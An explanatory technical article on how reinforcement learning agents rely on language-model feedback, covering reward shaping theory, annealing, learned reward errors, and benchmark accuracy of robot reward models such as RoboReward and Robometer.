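# Reliance on language-model feedback in reinforcement learning agents

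## Where a language model enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play games, steer robots and control traffic signals. Training usually takes a very large number of attempts, and in recent years researchers have tried to reduce that number by using language models. Model feedback is any score, preference, action advice or hint that a language model gives a learning agent. Some of these models are vision-language models, which also take images or video as input.

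Language-model feedback can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also be wrong, change with the wording of the prompt, or become unavailable. Reliance is how much an agent's learning or performance depends on the feedback being available and correct. Autonomy is the agent's ability to act well without the model and to reject its advice when it is wrong.

### Learning to open a door

In a simple example, an agent is in a small room divided into square cells. A key lies somewhere on the floor, and one wall has a locked door. The agent can turn, step forward, pick up an object, or try to open whatever is in front of it. It gets a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the door opens or time runs out.

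The state is the full situation at a given moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action. For each state, it gives a probability to every action, and before training those probabilities are close to random. The reward of 1 for opening the door is the environment reward, meaning it comes from the task itself.

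The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The discount factor therefore creates a mild preference for short routes. If γ were 0, only the last action, opening the door, would have any value, and if γ were 1, a detour would not reduce the value of the reward.

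A reward at the end of an episode does not show which of the earlier actions earned it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this the credit assignment problem, and the usual tool for it is the advantage. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its current policy. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the agent faces the key and V is 0.30. If Q is 0.45 for picking up the key and 0.20 for turning away, the advantages of those actions are +0.15 and −0.10. The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, commonly with a second network called the critic.

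Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the common training algorithm in this area. The agent plays a batch of steps, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits how far one batch can push. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

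where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Say that picking up the key had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, and that ε is 0.2. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 then brings no further gain from that sample, so one lucky episode cannot rewrite the whole policy. The agent plays a new batch with the updated policy and repeats the process.

PPO uses a reward in the same way to compute the advantage whether it comes from the environment or a language model, and it reinforces actions that earn a mistaken reward as readily as those that earn a correct one.

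### MiniGrid and BabyAI

Rooms like this one come from MiniGrid, a set of two-dimensional grid worlds. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced MiniGrid along with a series of instruction-following tasks built on it, also called BabyAI. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it, and three numbers describe each cell's object, its colour and its state (such as whether a door is open, closed or locked). BabyAI adds instructions in a small artificial subset of English, such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". It began with 19 levels of rising difficulty and a hand-written bot that can demonstrate a solution to any of them. The collection has since grown, and version 3.0.0 of EnvPool, a software library for running many environments in parallel, lists 81 MiniGrid and 96 BabyAI environments.

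Two of the standard tasks, both from the Farama Foundation, resemble the running example. *Unlock* ends when the agent opens a locked door. In *Door Key*, the agent must fetch a key, unlock the door and then walk to a goal square. Both give a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that succeeds on the last allowed step receives only 0.1.

These worlds run fast, at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop. They also suit the study of reliance, because the program tracks exactly where the key is, so a researcher can check whether a piece of advice was right. The drawback is that a text-only model needs the grid described in words. *PriorZero* (2026), for example, uses a server that turns the 7 by 7 view into a structured description. A poor translation can cause ungrounded output, more commonly called hallucination. This is feedback that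 does not match the actual state or rules of the environment, such as advice to fetch a key that the agent already holds.

### Why a single reward teaches slowly

An environment reward is sparse when it comes rarely, often only when the task is finished. Suppose the shortest solution in the key room takes 12 actions and an untrained agent picks each action at random from seven. Its chance of producing exactly that sequence is one in 7¹², or about 14 billion. Its chance of opening the door is far higher because many longer sequences also work, but it still fails in nearly all of its early episodes. An agent that fetches the key but runs out of time gets a reward of 0, the same as one that only turns in place.

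With almost no successes to learn from, the critic predicts roughly the same value for every state. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) point out in *MIRA* that the estimated advantages are then near zero or mostly noise, which gives PPO little signal for improving the policy.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how much practice this takes. Their PPO agent needed about 16,000 to 17,000 episodes to learn to reach a red ball in 99% of attempts, in a room where the only distractions were grey boxes. It needed 2.2 to 2.7 million episodes to learn to put one object next to another, which the bot does in about 12 steps on average. Neither task has a locked door. The Farama Foundation warns that its *Locked Room* environment, which has six rooms and a key in one of them, will be extremely difficult to solve with plain reinforcement learning alone.

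The same experiments give a rough idea of how much help at every step could reduce training. Agents that imitated the bot needed 245,000 to 323,000 demonstrations to learn the object-placing task, roughly an eighth of the number of episodes that PPO needed. But the bot's programmers built it around the rules of these tasks and gave it direct access to the structure of each instruction. A language model has general knowledge, such as that an agent must pick up a key before opening a door with it, but has no comparable guarantee of being right about the agent's room.

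### Six places for the model

The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts language models by role: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker, and generator of simulated experience. To study reliance, it helps to sort them by when they have to be queried and whether the finished agent still needs them.

| Way in | What the model supplies in the key room | When it is queried | Does the finished agent need it? |
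|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring steps | A number for each move, higher near the key | Every step or every batch | No |
| Ranking pairs | Which of two clips shows more progress | In bulk before training, sometimes during it | No |
| Advising actions | "Pick up the key now" | Anywhere from every step to a few chosen states | No, if the policy has learned the advice |
| Adding hints | An extra input, such as "go left" | Every step or every few steps | Yes, unless training included missing hints |
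| Proposing subgoals | Find key, take key, reach door, open door | Once, or rarely during training | Only if the policy takes the subgoal as input |
| Writing reward code | A short program that pays for holding the key | Once, or between training runs | No |

Per-step feedback scores single actions or states. A vision-language model can produce these scores by comparing a picture with a sentence. MineCLIP, a model for Minecraft, scores how well the last few video frames match a written goal. RoboReward and Robometer do something similar for robots. The agent adds the score to the environment reward. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over. An agent that earns extra reward near the key could likewise learn to stay there.

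When a language model gives feedback by ranking outcomes, most of the queries to it can happen before the agent's training begins. In the Motif system, built for the dungeon game NetHack, a language model reads pairs of game captions and picks the preferable one. The researchers then train a small reward model on those choices, and its score serves as the agent's reward. The language model is no longer needed after that, but its errors remain in the reward model. A wrong preference about locked doors, for example, would distort the reward in every episode with a locked door.

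With action advice, the language model acts as teacher and the agent as student. In LLM4Teach, for example, the student imitates the teacher's choices. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025) describes a method that queries the model more sparingly, starting with an agent that has already trained and stopped improving. Given a written record of past episodes, the model identifies the critical states, where the choice of action matters most for later reward, and suggests a better action for each. Those suggestions go into a lookup table that overrides the agent during further training. In one version, the model also scores the agent's actions at the critical states, and the agent adds a weighted share of that score to its reward. The method limits its queries because training in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, often takes more than a million episodes. Since the table picks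 the actions at the critical states, only a test without it can show whether the policy has learned those actions.

A language model can give the agent hints about what to do. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) adds suggested actions to the agent's observations as soft constraints, which the agent can learn to follow or ignore. In three BabyAI environments, this raised performance by up to 71% and cut the experience needed by up to a factor of nine, with the largest gains on the complex sparse-reward tasks. The paper identifies the overhead of frequent queries as the main limitation. Another drawback is that the policy learns to act on the observation and the hint together, so of the possible designs, this one most easily makes the language model a permanent part of the agent.

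A language model can write subgoals, which break the long wait for reward into shorter ones. MIRA, for instance, stores these subgoals in a memory that the agent extends with its own successes. In Nourzad and Joe-Wong's comparison on a key-and-door task with distracting objects, MIRA made about 30 language-model queries per run, a method with model-written reward code made over 50, and LLM4Teach made more than 500.

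One advantage of reward code is that a person can read it before any agent trains on it. In the Eureka system, a language model writes several candidate reward functions in Python, PPO trains an agent on each, and the model revises the functions based on the results. The model also receives the simulator's source code, and the functions it writes can read the simulator's true state, so Eureka depends much less on the model's interpretation of images. Another system, code as reward, also tests whether a function gives high reward to recorded expert behaviour and low reward to random behaviour.

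### Three kinds of reliance

An agent relies on the model during training if it would learn more slowly, or not at all, without the feedback. This reliance can be harmless once the agent has learned the task, but it matters if the model's feedback is wrong during training, or if the task changes later and the agent has to learn again without help. Nourzad and Joe-Wong warn that frequent supervision can interfere with the agent's own learning signal and make it less able to adapt if the model becomes unavailable.

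Reliance in operation is a property of the finished agent. If the policy depends on a hint at every step and the connection to the language model drops, the agent may stand at a door with the key in hand and do nothing useful. Many designs try to prevent this by annealing, which means reducing the weight of model feedback during training, usually to zero.

Annealing a language model's feedback does not necessarily remove what the policy has already learned from it, so the model's influence can persist after the last query. Nourzad and Joe-Wong built MIRA's memory with several language models and found that the recommendations from Google's Gemma 3 included checking the door after every pickup, which added steps and hurt the agent's performance. Their comparison shows that a poor recommendation can become behaviour, but it covers training, so it doesn't show how long such behaviour lasts once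 the feedback has faded.

An agent can have one of these kinds of reliance without the others. For example, an agent trained on reward code written by a language model doesn't need the model once it is deployed, but a bad assumption in that code may still affect every action the agent takes.

### What each kind of study can answer

Theorists study which kinds of wrong feedback leave the best policy unchanged, and how much harm other kinds can do. Their results hold for any model that meets their assumptions, but whether a real model does must be checked separately. Accuracy checks do this directly by comparing a model's scores with human labels or the true state before any agent trains. These checks require few resources, but a good average can mislead because a learning agent moves towards states with high scores, including those where the score is too high.

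Researchers can train the same agent with and without language-model feedback and measure the difference in learning, but this comparison rarely isolates its cause. To investigate the cause, they deliberately corrupt the feedback, for example by rewarding the agent for reaching the wrong door in one episode out of ten, although these artificial errors may be less systematic than a language model's own. They can also change only the prompt or only the model to see how much a result depends on the particular set-up.

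In removal experiments, researchers switch the model off and observe what the agent can still do. This is the most direct test of reliance in operation. The success rate alone would not reveal a leftover habit such as the repeated door check, because the agent still opens the door but takes longer to do so.

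## What theory guarantees when feedback is wrong

Adding a language model's scores to the environment reward can change which policy is best, even when the scores are reasonable. This problem predates language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent could therefore earn reward for the same progress repeatedly, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

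### Paying for the change in score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one way of paying extra reward never changes which policies are best. Let Φ(s) be any score for state s, known as its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the environment reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Roughly, the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses when it moves to one with a lower score. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

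(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, this telescoping sum leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends there and the final state has a score of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total also approaches −Φ(s₀), provided the scores stay within fixed limits.

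The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the score of its starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds even if Φ is inaccurate, including when a model scores the states at random or backwards.

The same reasoning applies from any later state. Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage does not change. For the agent facing the key, V was 0.30 and the two Q values were 0.45 and 0.20. If a model wrongly gives this state a score of 0.80, V becomes −0.50 and the Q values become −0.35 and −0.60, but the advantages are still +0.15 and −0.10. Klassen's slides note that this holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. This is useful because trained networks are rarely exactly optimal.

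Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, no other form of extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to be safe, because each changes the best policy in some environment. Other forms can be safe under additional assumptions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several, including one that corrects the extra reward using the agent's value estimates.

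### A loop between two states

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a model scores state B as 1 and state A as 0, although B is no closer to the goal. The agent starts in A, and reaching the goal is worth 1. If the agent receives the score itself on each arrival at B, going back and forth forever earns

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The loop is worth more than five times as much as the goal. With potential-based shaping, the move to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 after one step of discounting, so the loop earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

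Standing still is another way to exploit a wrong score. The table gives the extra return for both behaviours under three payment rules.

| Extra reward for each move | Loop between A and B | Go to B and stay there |
|---|---|---|
| New score | 5.26 | 10 |
| New score − old score | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.9 × new score − old score | 0 | 0 |

The middle rule looks almost the same as shaping, but it omits the discount factor, so a loss one step after a gain does not fully cancel it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) uses this rule with scores learned from a language model's rankings. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) object that the 2024 version of the method can therefore lead to sub-optimal policies.

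Lin's method keeps rewards small when the language model's rankings are inconsistent. It has the model rank the same two states several times and trains a scorer on the answers. The scorer treats the probability of preferring one state as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. If the model prefers each state half the time, the best fit is d = 0, and the agent gets no reward for moving between them. If it prefers one state nine times out of ten, d is about 2.2. A mistake that the model repeats every time still produces a large reward.

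The scores of final states also matter. Suppose the episode ends if the agent falls into a pit, and the model gives the pit a score of 2. Falling in would earn 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than reaching the goal, and no later step would subtract it. Setting the score of every final state to zero removes this incentive. Müller and Kudenko do this in a method that turns a vision-language model's rankings of images into a potential. They also keep all other scores below 0.9, though the proof doesn't require it. This limit ensures that the step that reaches a goal worth 1 still has a positive reward after the agent's previous score is subtracted.

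### Why wrong scores can still slow learning

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but it does not guarantee that the agent finds that policy quickly. Bahrpeyma explains that for an agent that keeps its values in a table, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. A wrong score therefore acts as a wrong initial estimate, which the agent has to correct through experience. If the language model gives a dead end a high score, the agent may keep returning there until its estimate has fallen far enough.

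A good score has the opposite effect. If Φ(s) equaled the return of the best policy from s, the agent would start with the right values and have very little left to learn, so designers often try to use an estimate of that return as the potential.

In theory, potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a neural network trained on a limited budget may never find that policy. Bahrpeyma describes experiments in which adding the same constant to every score measurably changed how well deep reinforcement learning worked, although in theory this should make no difference. Other researchers found settings where potential-based shaping substantially reduced performance.

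### Scores that change during training

A language model may give the same state different scores on different occasions. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the proof to scores that change over time. Their extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. In practice, the program has to store the score of each state when the agent arrives and subtract that same number when it leaves. The terms then cancel as before, even if the scores never settle.

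Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. The agent received −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one version, the program drew a new random score between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered a state. In another, the upper limit of the random score was the distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. In both versions the agent learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than an agent without shaping. The agent kept a table of values for a small maze, so the experiment illustrates the proof well but provides little evidence about neural networks learning from images.

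The guarantee fails if the program has the model score a state again when the agent leaves it. Suppose the model scores B as 1 when the agent arrives and 0.4 when it leaves. The first loop then earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, and repeating it forever earns 0.54/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.84, which is again more than the goal. If the two scores differ only by chance and have the same average, the gains and losses still cancel on average, and the reward is just noisier. The greater danger is a systematic difference, which could arise if the prompt always shows the old state first and the new state second, since the model might give a higher score to whichever comes second.

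Müller and Kudenko's agent learns from stored past steps and recalculates their shaping rewards whenever the potential changes. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if the program updates only the arrival score of each step. If it updates both scores, each recalculation is valid shaping, but the agent learns from a series of different rewards, which Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover. Bahrpeyma therefore treats the method's guarantee as unverified. The published algorithm appears to update both scores. If so, the best policy stays the same after each update, but it remains unclear how well the agent learns while its rewards keep changing.

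### Advice about actions

Scoring actions is harder than scoring states. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s,a), which can differ between actions. The agent then has to add Φ(s,a) back before it compares actions, or the advice can change its final choice.

Dynamic potential-based advice, a method from 2015, was meant to let an agent learn from arbitrary advice without changing which policy is optimal. It learned a potential from the advice during training, and its designers argued that no correction was necessary if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies a mistake in the proof. The agent has to correct for the current potential, which is no longer zero once learning has begun. In a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves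 away from the goal, an agent using the method failed to learn the best route, and more exploration did not help.

With the right correction, the agent found the best route despite bad advice, but good advice now made it learn more slowly than it would have with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues concluded that neither version handled arbitrary advice satisfactorily, and proposed another that reduces the advice's influence to zero.

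### The argument for annealing

Policy invariant explicit shaping leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q values from the environment and, separately, a value for following the advice. When it chooses an action, it multiplies the advice value by a weight and adds the result to the Q value. The weight starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode. Once it reaches zero, the agent uses only the Q values to choose actions.

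The same argument applies to a language model's score H when the agent trains on R + wH, where R is the environment reward and w is a weight. While w is above zero, a wrong score can make the wrong policy best. When w is 0, the agent trains on R alone, so the best policy is the same as it would be without the model. This holds for any H, even one that isn't potential-based. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) make a related argument in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* for a model-derived term that they add to the advantage and expect to become negligible late in training.

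Restoring the objective does not by itself undo what the agent has learned. Q-learning with its values stored in a table recovers from any starting point if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces its learning rate. PPO with a neural network has no comparable general guarantee.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent receives w times the score each time it reaches B. The loop is then worth 5.26w, which exceeds the goal's value of 1 until w falls below 0.19. If w falls steadily from 1 to 0, looping is the better policy for the first 81% of the schedule, so the agent has only the last 19%, plus any training afterwards, to learn something else.

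By the time poor guidance has been annealed away, the agent may rarely try anything except what that guidance taught it. Suppose opening a door requires four particular actions in a row, and the agent's habit has reduced the probability of each to 1%. Its chance of completing the sequence is one in 100 million. An untrained agent choosing at random from seven actions has a chance of one in 2,401. If the reward is sparse, the agent with the habit might never see a success, and the environment reward then can't correct the habit. In such a case, poor guidance followed by annealing leaves the agent worse off than no guidance.

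The choice of schedule therefore matters. In the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several settings for each kind of advice and got the best results by removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. Someone using a new language model would not know in advance which schedule to pick.

Annealing can also interfere with potential-based shaping. If the weight changes while the agent is in B, the agent may gain 0.9 on arrival at full weight and lose only half the usual amount on departure. Bahrpeyma's solution is to make the weight part of the potential:

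F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

Here w and w′ are the weights at the times the agent arrived in s and s′. A simpler solution is to change the weight only between episodes, so that the potential stays fixed within each episode.

### When the model is the only judge

Many tasks have no environment reward. A robot folding a towel, for example, may have no sensor that can detect whether the towel is folded. Annealing the weight on the language model's feedback to zero can't help here, because the agent would have no reward left.

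Potential-based shaping doesn't help either. With no environment reward and a final score of zero, every policy from the same starting state has a return of −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. To learn anything, a method that trains on score changes alone has to break one of the shaping conditions. Without discounting, the score changes in Lin's method add up to the last score minus the first, so the agent aims for the final state the model scores highest. Lin still needed a penalty for each step to stop the agent from exploiting the reward.

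The model's scores may still be accurate enough to serve as the reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied how much accuracy this requires. They measured the average difference between a learned reward and the true reward over a dataset, and asked how much regret the best policy under the learned reward could have. Regret is the true return that the agent misses out on, as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies.

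Two results have been proved for environments with a finite number of states and actions. If the data include every combination of state and action, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data sets on which a learned reward can stay within that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen when the data contain very few of the situations that a bad policy would visit. These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that a typical reward model will fail.

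A version of the key room shows both results. Suppose it has 1,000 state-action pairs, and the data contain each equally often. The learned reward is correct for 999 of them but gives 1 instead of 0 for walking into the wall in one corner, so its average error is 0.001. With γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps walking into the wall there earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while opening the door earns 1 once, so the best policy under the learned reward never opens the door.

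Now suppose the average error is at most 0.00001. The errors on all 1,000 combinations then add up to at most 0.01, so walking into the wall forever can earn at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the door takes 12 actions to open, the true return is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and the errors can reduce this by at most 0.01. Opening the door is therefore certain to earn more than never opening it. But the required accuracy rises with the size of the environment. With a million equally common combinations, the same guarantee requires an average error of at most 0.00000001, and a robot's camera can produce far more than a million different images.

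In practice, the data usually cover situations much less evenly than this. They tend to come from people or earlier policies, and a learning agent soon reaches situations that neither visited. Bahrpeyma describes the same risk for reward models trained on preferences, which can be accurate on their comparison data and still give high scores to bad behaviour elsewhere. A common precaution is to penalise the agent for moving too far from a reference policy, but Fluri and colleagues showed that similar failures can still occur with this kind of penalty.

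### Which result applies to which use

What protects an agent depends less on the kind of model than on how the agent uses its output.

| Use of model feedback | Relevant result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores added as a discounted change | Potential-based shaping | The program reuses each arrival score and sets final scores to zero |
| Step scores added directly, then reduced to zero | Annealing | The agent can still unlearn bad habits |
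| Rankings or reward code as the only reward | Fluri and colleagues | The reward is accurate wherever the agent might go |
| Action advice | Annealing | The agent eventually chooses without the advice |
| Rewards for subgoals | Potential-based shaping | The score depends on which subgoals are complete now |
| Hints in the agent's input | None of the three | – |

If the task has an environment reward, rankings and reward code can define a potential, which puts them in the first row of the table. Müller and Kudenko use rankings this way, and a language model could write code for a potential instead of a complete reward function.

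For subgoals, the potential can measure how many the agent has completed. Suppose holding the key raises the potential from 0 to 0.5. The agent gains reward when it picks up the key and loses that reward when it drops the key, so repeating the two actions earns no net reward. A fixed bonus for every pickup would reward this repetition.

Hints don't change the environment reward, so the right action still earns more reward even when a hint is bad. But the three results don't cover how a policy will behave when it suddenly loses an input it has always had.

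## Measured accuracy of model feedback before any training

Researchers check a model's accuracy by having it judge recorded attempts and comparing its judgments with human judgments or simulator data. Much of the recent work concerns robots because real environments, unlike grid worlds, have no program that tracks their state, such as whether a kitchen drawer is open.

### Making failures out of successes

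A test of this kind needs recordings of failure, which are scarce. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists of demonstrations in which the robot nearly always succeeds. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures out of these successes in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot on the stove has partly succeeded if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and has failed if the new instruction is to clean the pot. Second, they cut videos short before the robot finished the task. They also added RoboArena, a set of robot trials that includes real failures, with progress scores from human evaluators.

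Each example has a score from 1 to 5 for the situation at the end of the video. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, and a 2 means a small change that falls well short of success. A 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means complete success. The researchers chose a progress scale after a simulation experiment in which policies learned nearly as well from a model's progress scores as from the true reward, but clearly worse from a model's pass-or-fail verdicts. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

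The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples and a test set of 2,831, called RoboRewardBench. The two sets share no task descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini helped plan the altered instructions and rejected examples whose score looked wrong. A person then checked every test example and discarded any with an unjustified score, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while deciding.

### How far off the models were

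Lee and colleagues gave 22 vision-language models the instruction and the video and asked for a score. They report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 and guessing at random would give 1.6.

| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
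|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Further training on the new examples turned Qwen3-VL 8B into RoboReward 8B and cut its error by a quarter. Most general models had an average error of nearly one point or more, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robot tasks, ranked eleventh. All the general models date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. But even then, newer models were not always more accurate, as GPT-5.2 had a larger error (0.887) than GPT-5.

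GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, because the model had helped to filter out examples whose scores did not match its own assessment. On RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the scores, the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B was slightly more accurate.

Errors also varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but by 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel. On a set of table-laying and coffee-making tasks, its error was 1.20, while that of Gemini 3 Flash, twelfth overall, was 0.10. Someone choosing a reward model for a particular robot can't learn much from the overall ranking.

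### Does benchmark accuracy predict training?

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a reward model's accuracy is linked to the success of policies trained with it. They took versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training, measured each version's error on unseen recordings, and used each version to train robot policies on three tasks. Accuracy correlated with the policies' final success rates at 0.83.

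They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy. When moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the arm succeeded in 5% of trials before training, 10% after training with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 50% with rewards from RoboReward 8B and 75% with rewards from a human. When opening a drawer, it succeeded in 10%, 45%, 80% and 90% of trials, in the same order. The two models rank in the same order as on the benchmark, but this compares only two models.

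*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested two reward models on about 10,000 recordings from each of four groups of simulated tasks. Both models did poorly on one group, and robot policies also gained least from training on that group. The paper attributes the small gain to the poor judgements, but four groups are too few to rule out that those tasks are harder.

These results suggest that a benchmark can rule out models that are much too inaccurate to train with, but I would not use them to choose a model with an error of 0.67 over one with 0.69.

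### Learning from comparisons

A failed attempt has no obvious progress score. In a video of a successful attempt, a researcher can score progress by elapsed time, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. But if a robot lifts a cup, drops it and reaches for it again, its progress doesn't match the elapsed time.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by training a model on comparisons as well as scores. The model receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the better attempt. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others pair a video of the right task with one of a different task, or an ordinary video with a copy that runs partly backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. Nobody has to score the failures, so the researchers could use over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

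For a single video, Robometer estimates progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete after each frame. For a pair of videos, it also gives a preference between them.

Liang and colleagues tested it on recordings from three universities that none of the compared models had trained on. They used two measures. Value-order correlation is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. Kendall's τ is calculated from attempts of different quality at the same task, as the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

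| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer without comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini, shown shuffled frames | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Leaving out the comparisons barely changed the first measure but halved the second. A clock would get a perfect value-order correlation on successful videos because time always moves forward, but it couldn't detect failure. Even with comparisons, Robometer picked the better of two attempts at the same task only 82.5% of the time. When the two videos showed different tasks, it was right 97.6% of the time.

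GPT-5 mini came second on RoboRewardBench but did very badly here. Liang and colleagues attribute this gap to RoboRewardBench's coarse scale and its focus on the end of the video. The prompts also differed, because the method they used for GPT-5 mini shuffles the frames and asks for the progress in each. A model that judges the outcome of an attempt well can apparently still be poor at tracking progress during it, which matters if the agent is to receive feedback at each step.

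### RoboReward's false positives

The Robometer paper compares two reward models, RoboReward and Robometer, used to train a real robot arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. The reward model determined when the arm had succeeded. RoboReward signaled success 51 times, and 45 of those were false positives. It often gave 5 out of 5 when the arm had moved some other object. Robometer signaled success 18 times, all correctly.

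This is not a like-for-like comparison. Each model judged attempts by the policy it was helping to train, so RoboReward's mistakes may have reinforced the behaviour it misjudged. Lee and colleagues also designed RoboReward to judge completed attempts, but here it could end an attempt early, which gave it many chances to report success too soon. Still, its benchmark error gave little indication that nearly nine in ten of its success verdicts could be wrong.

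### When both clips are poor

Comparisons don't require exact scores, but they become unreliable when neither option is good. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, call this query ambiguity. They trained simulated robot arms using a reward model that learned from the preferences of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The language model read two ten-step clips as lists of coordinates and chose the one that better achieved the goal. They counted a choice as correct if the chosen clip had the higher total under the task's built-in reward.

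When comparing pairs of clips from a button-pressing task, GPT-4o mini was right 58.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. Early in training, the arm mostly produces clips like a published example in which the gripper starts about 0.36 units from the button and ends about 0.39 units from it. If both clips in a pair drift away from the button, perhaps in different directions or one more smoothly than the other, a person might struggle to say which is better, although the built-in reward still ranks one higher.

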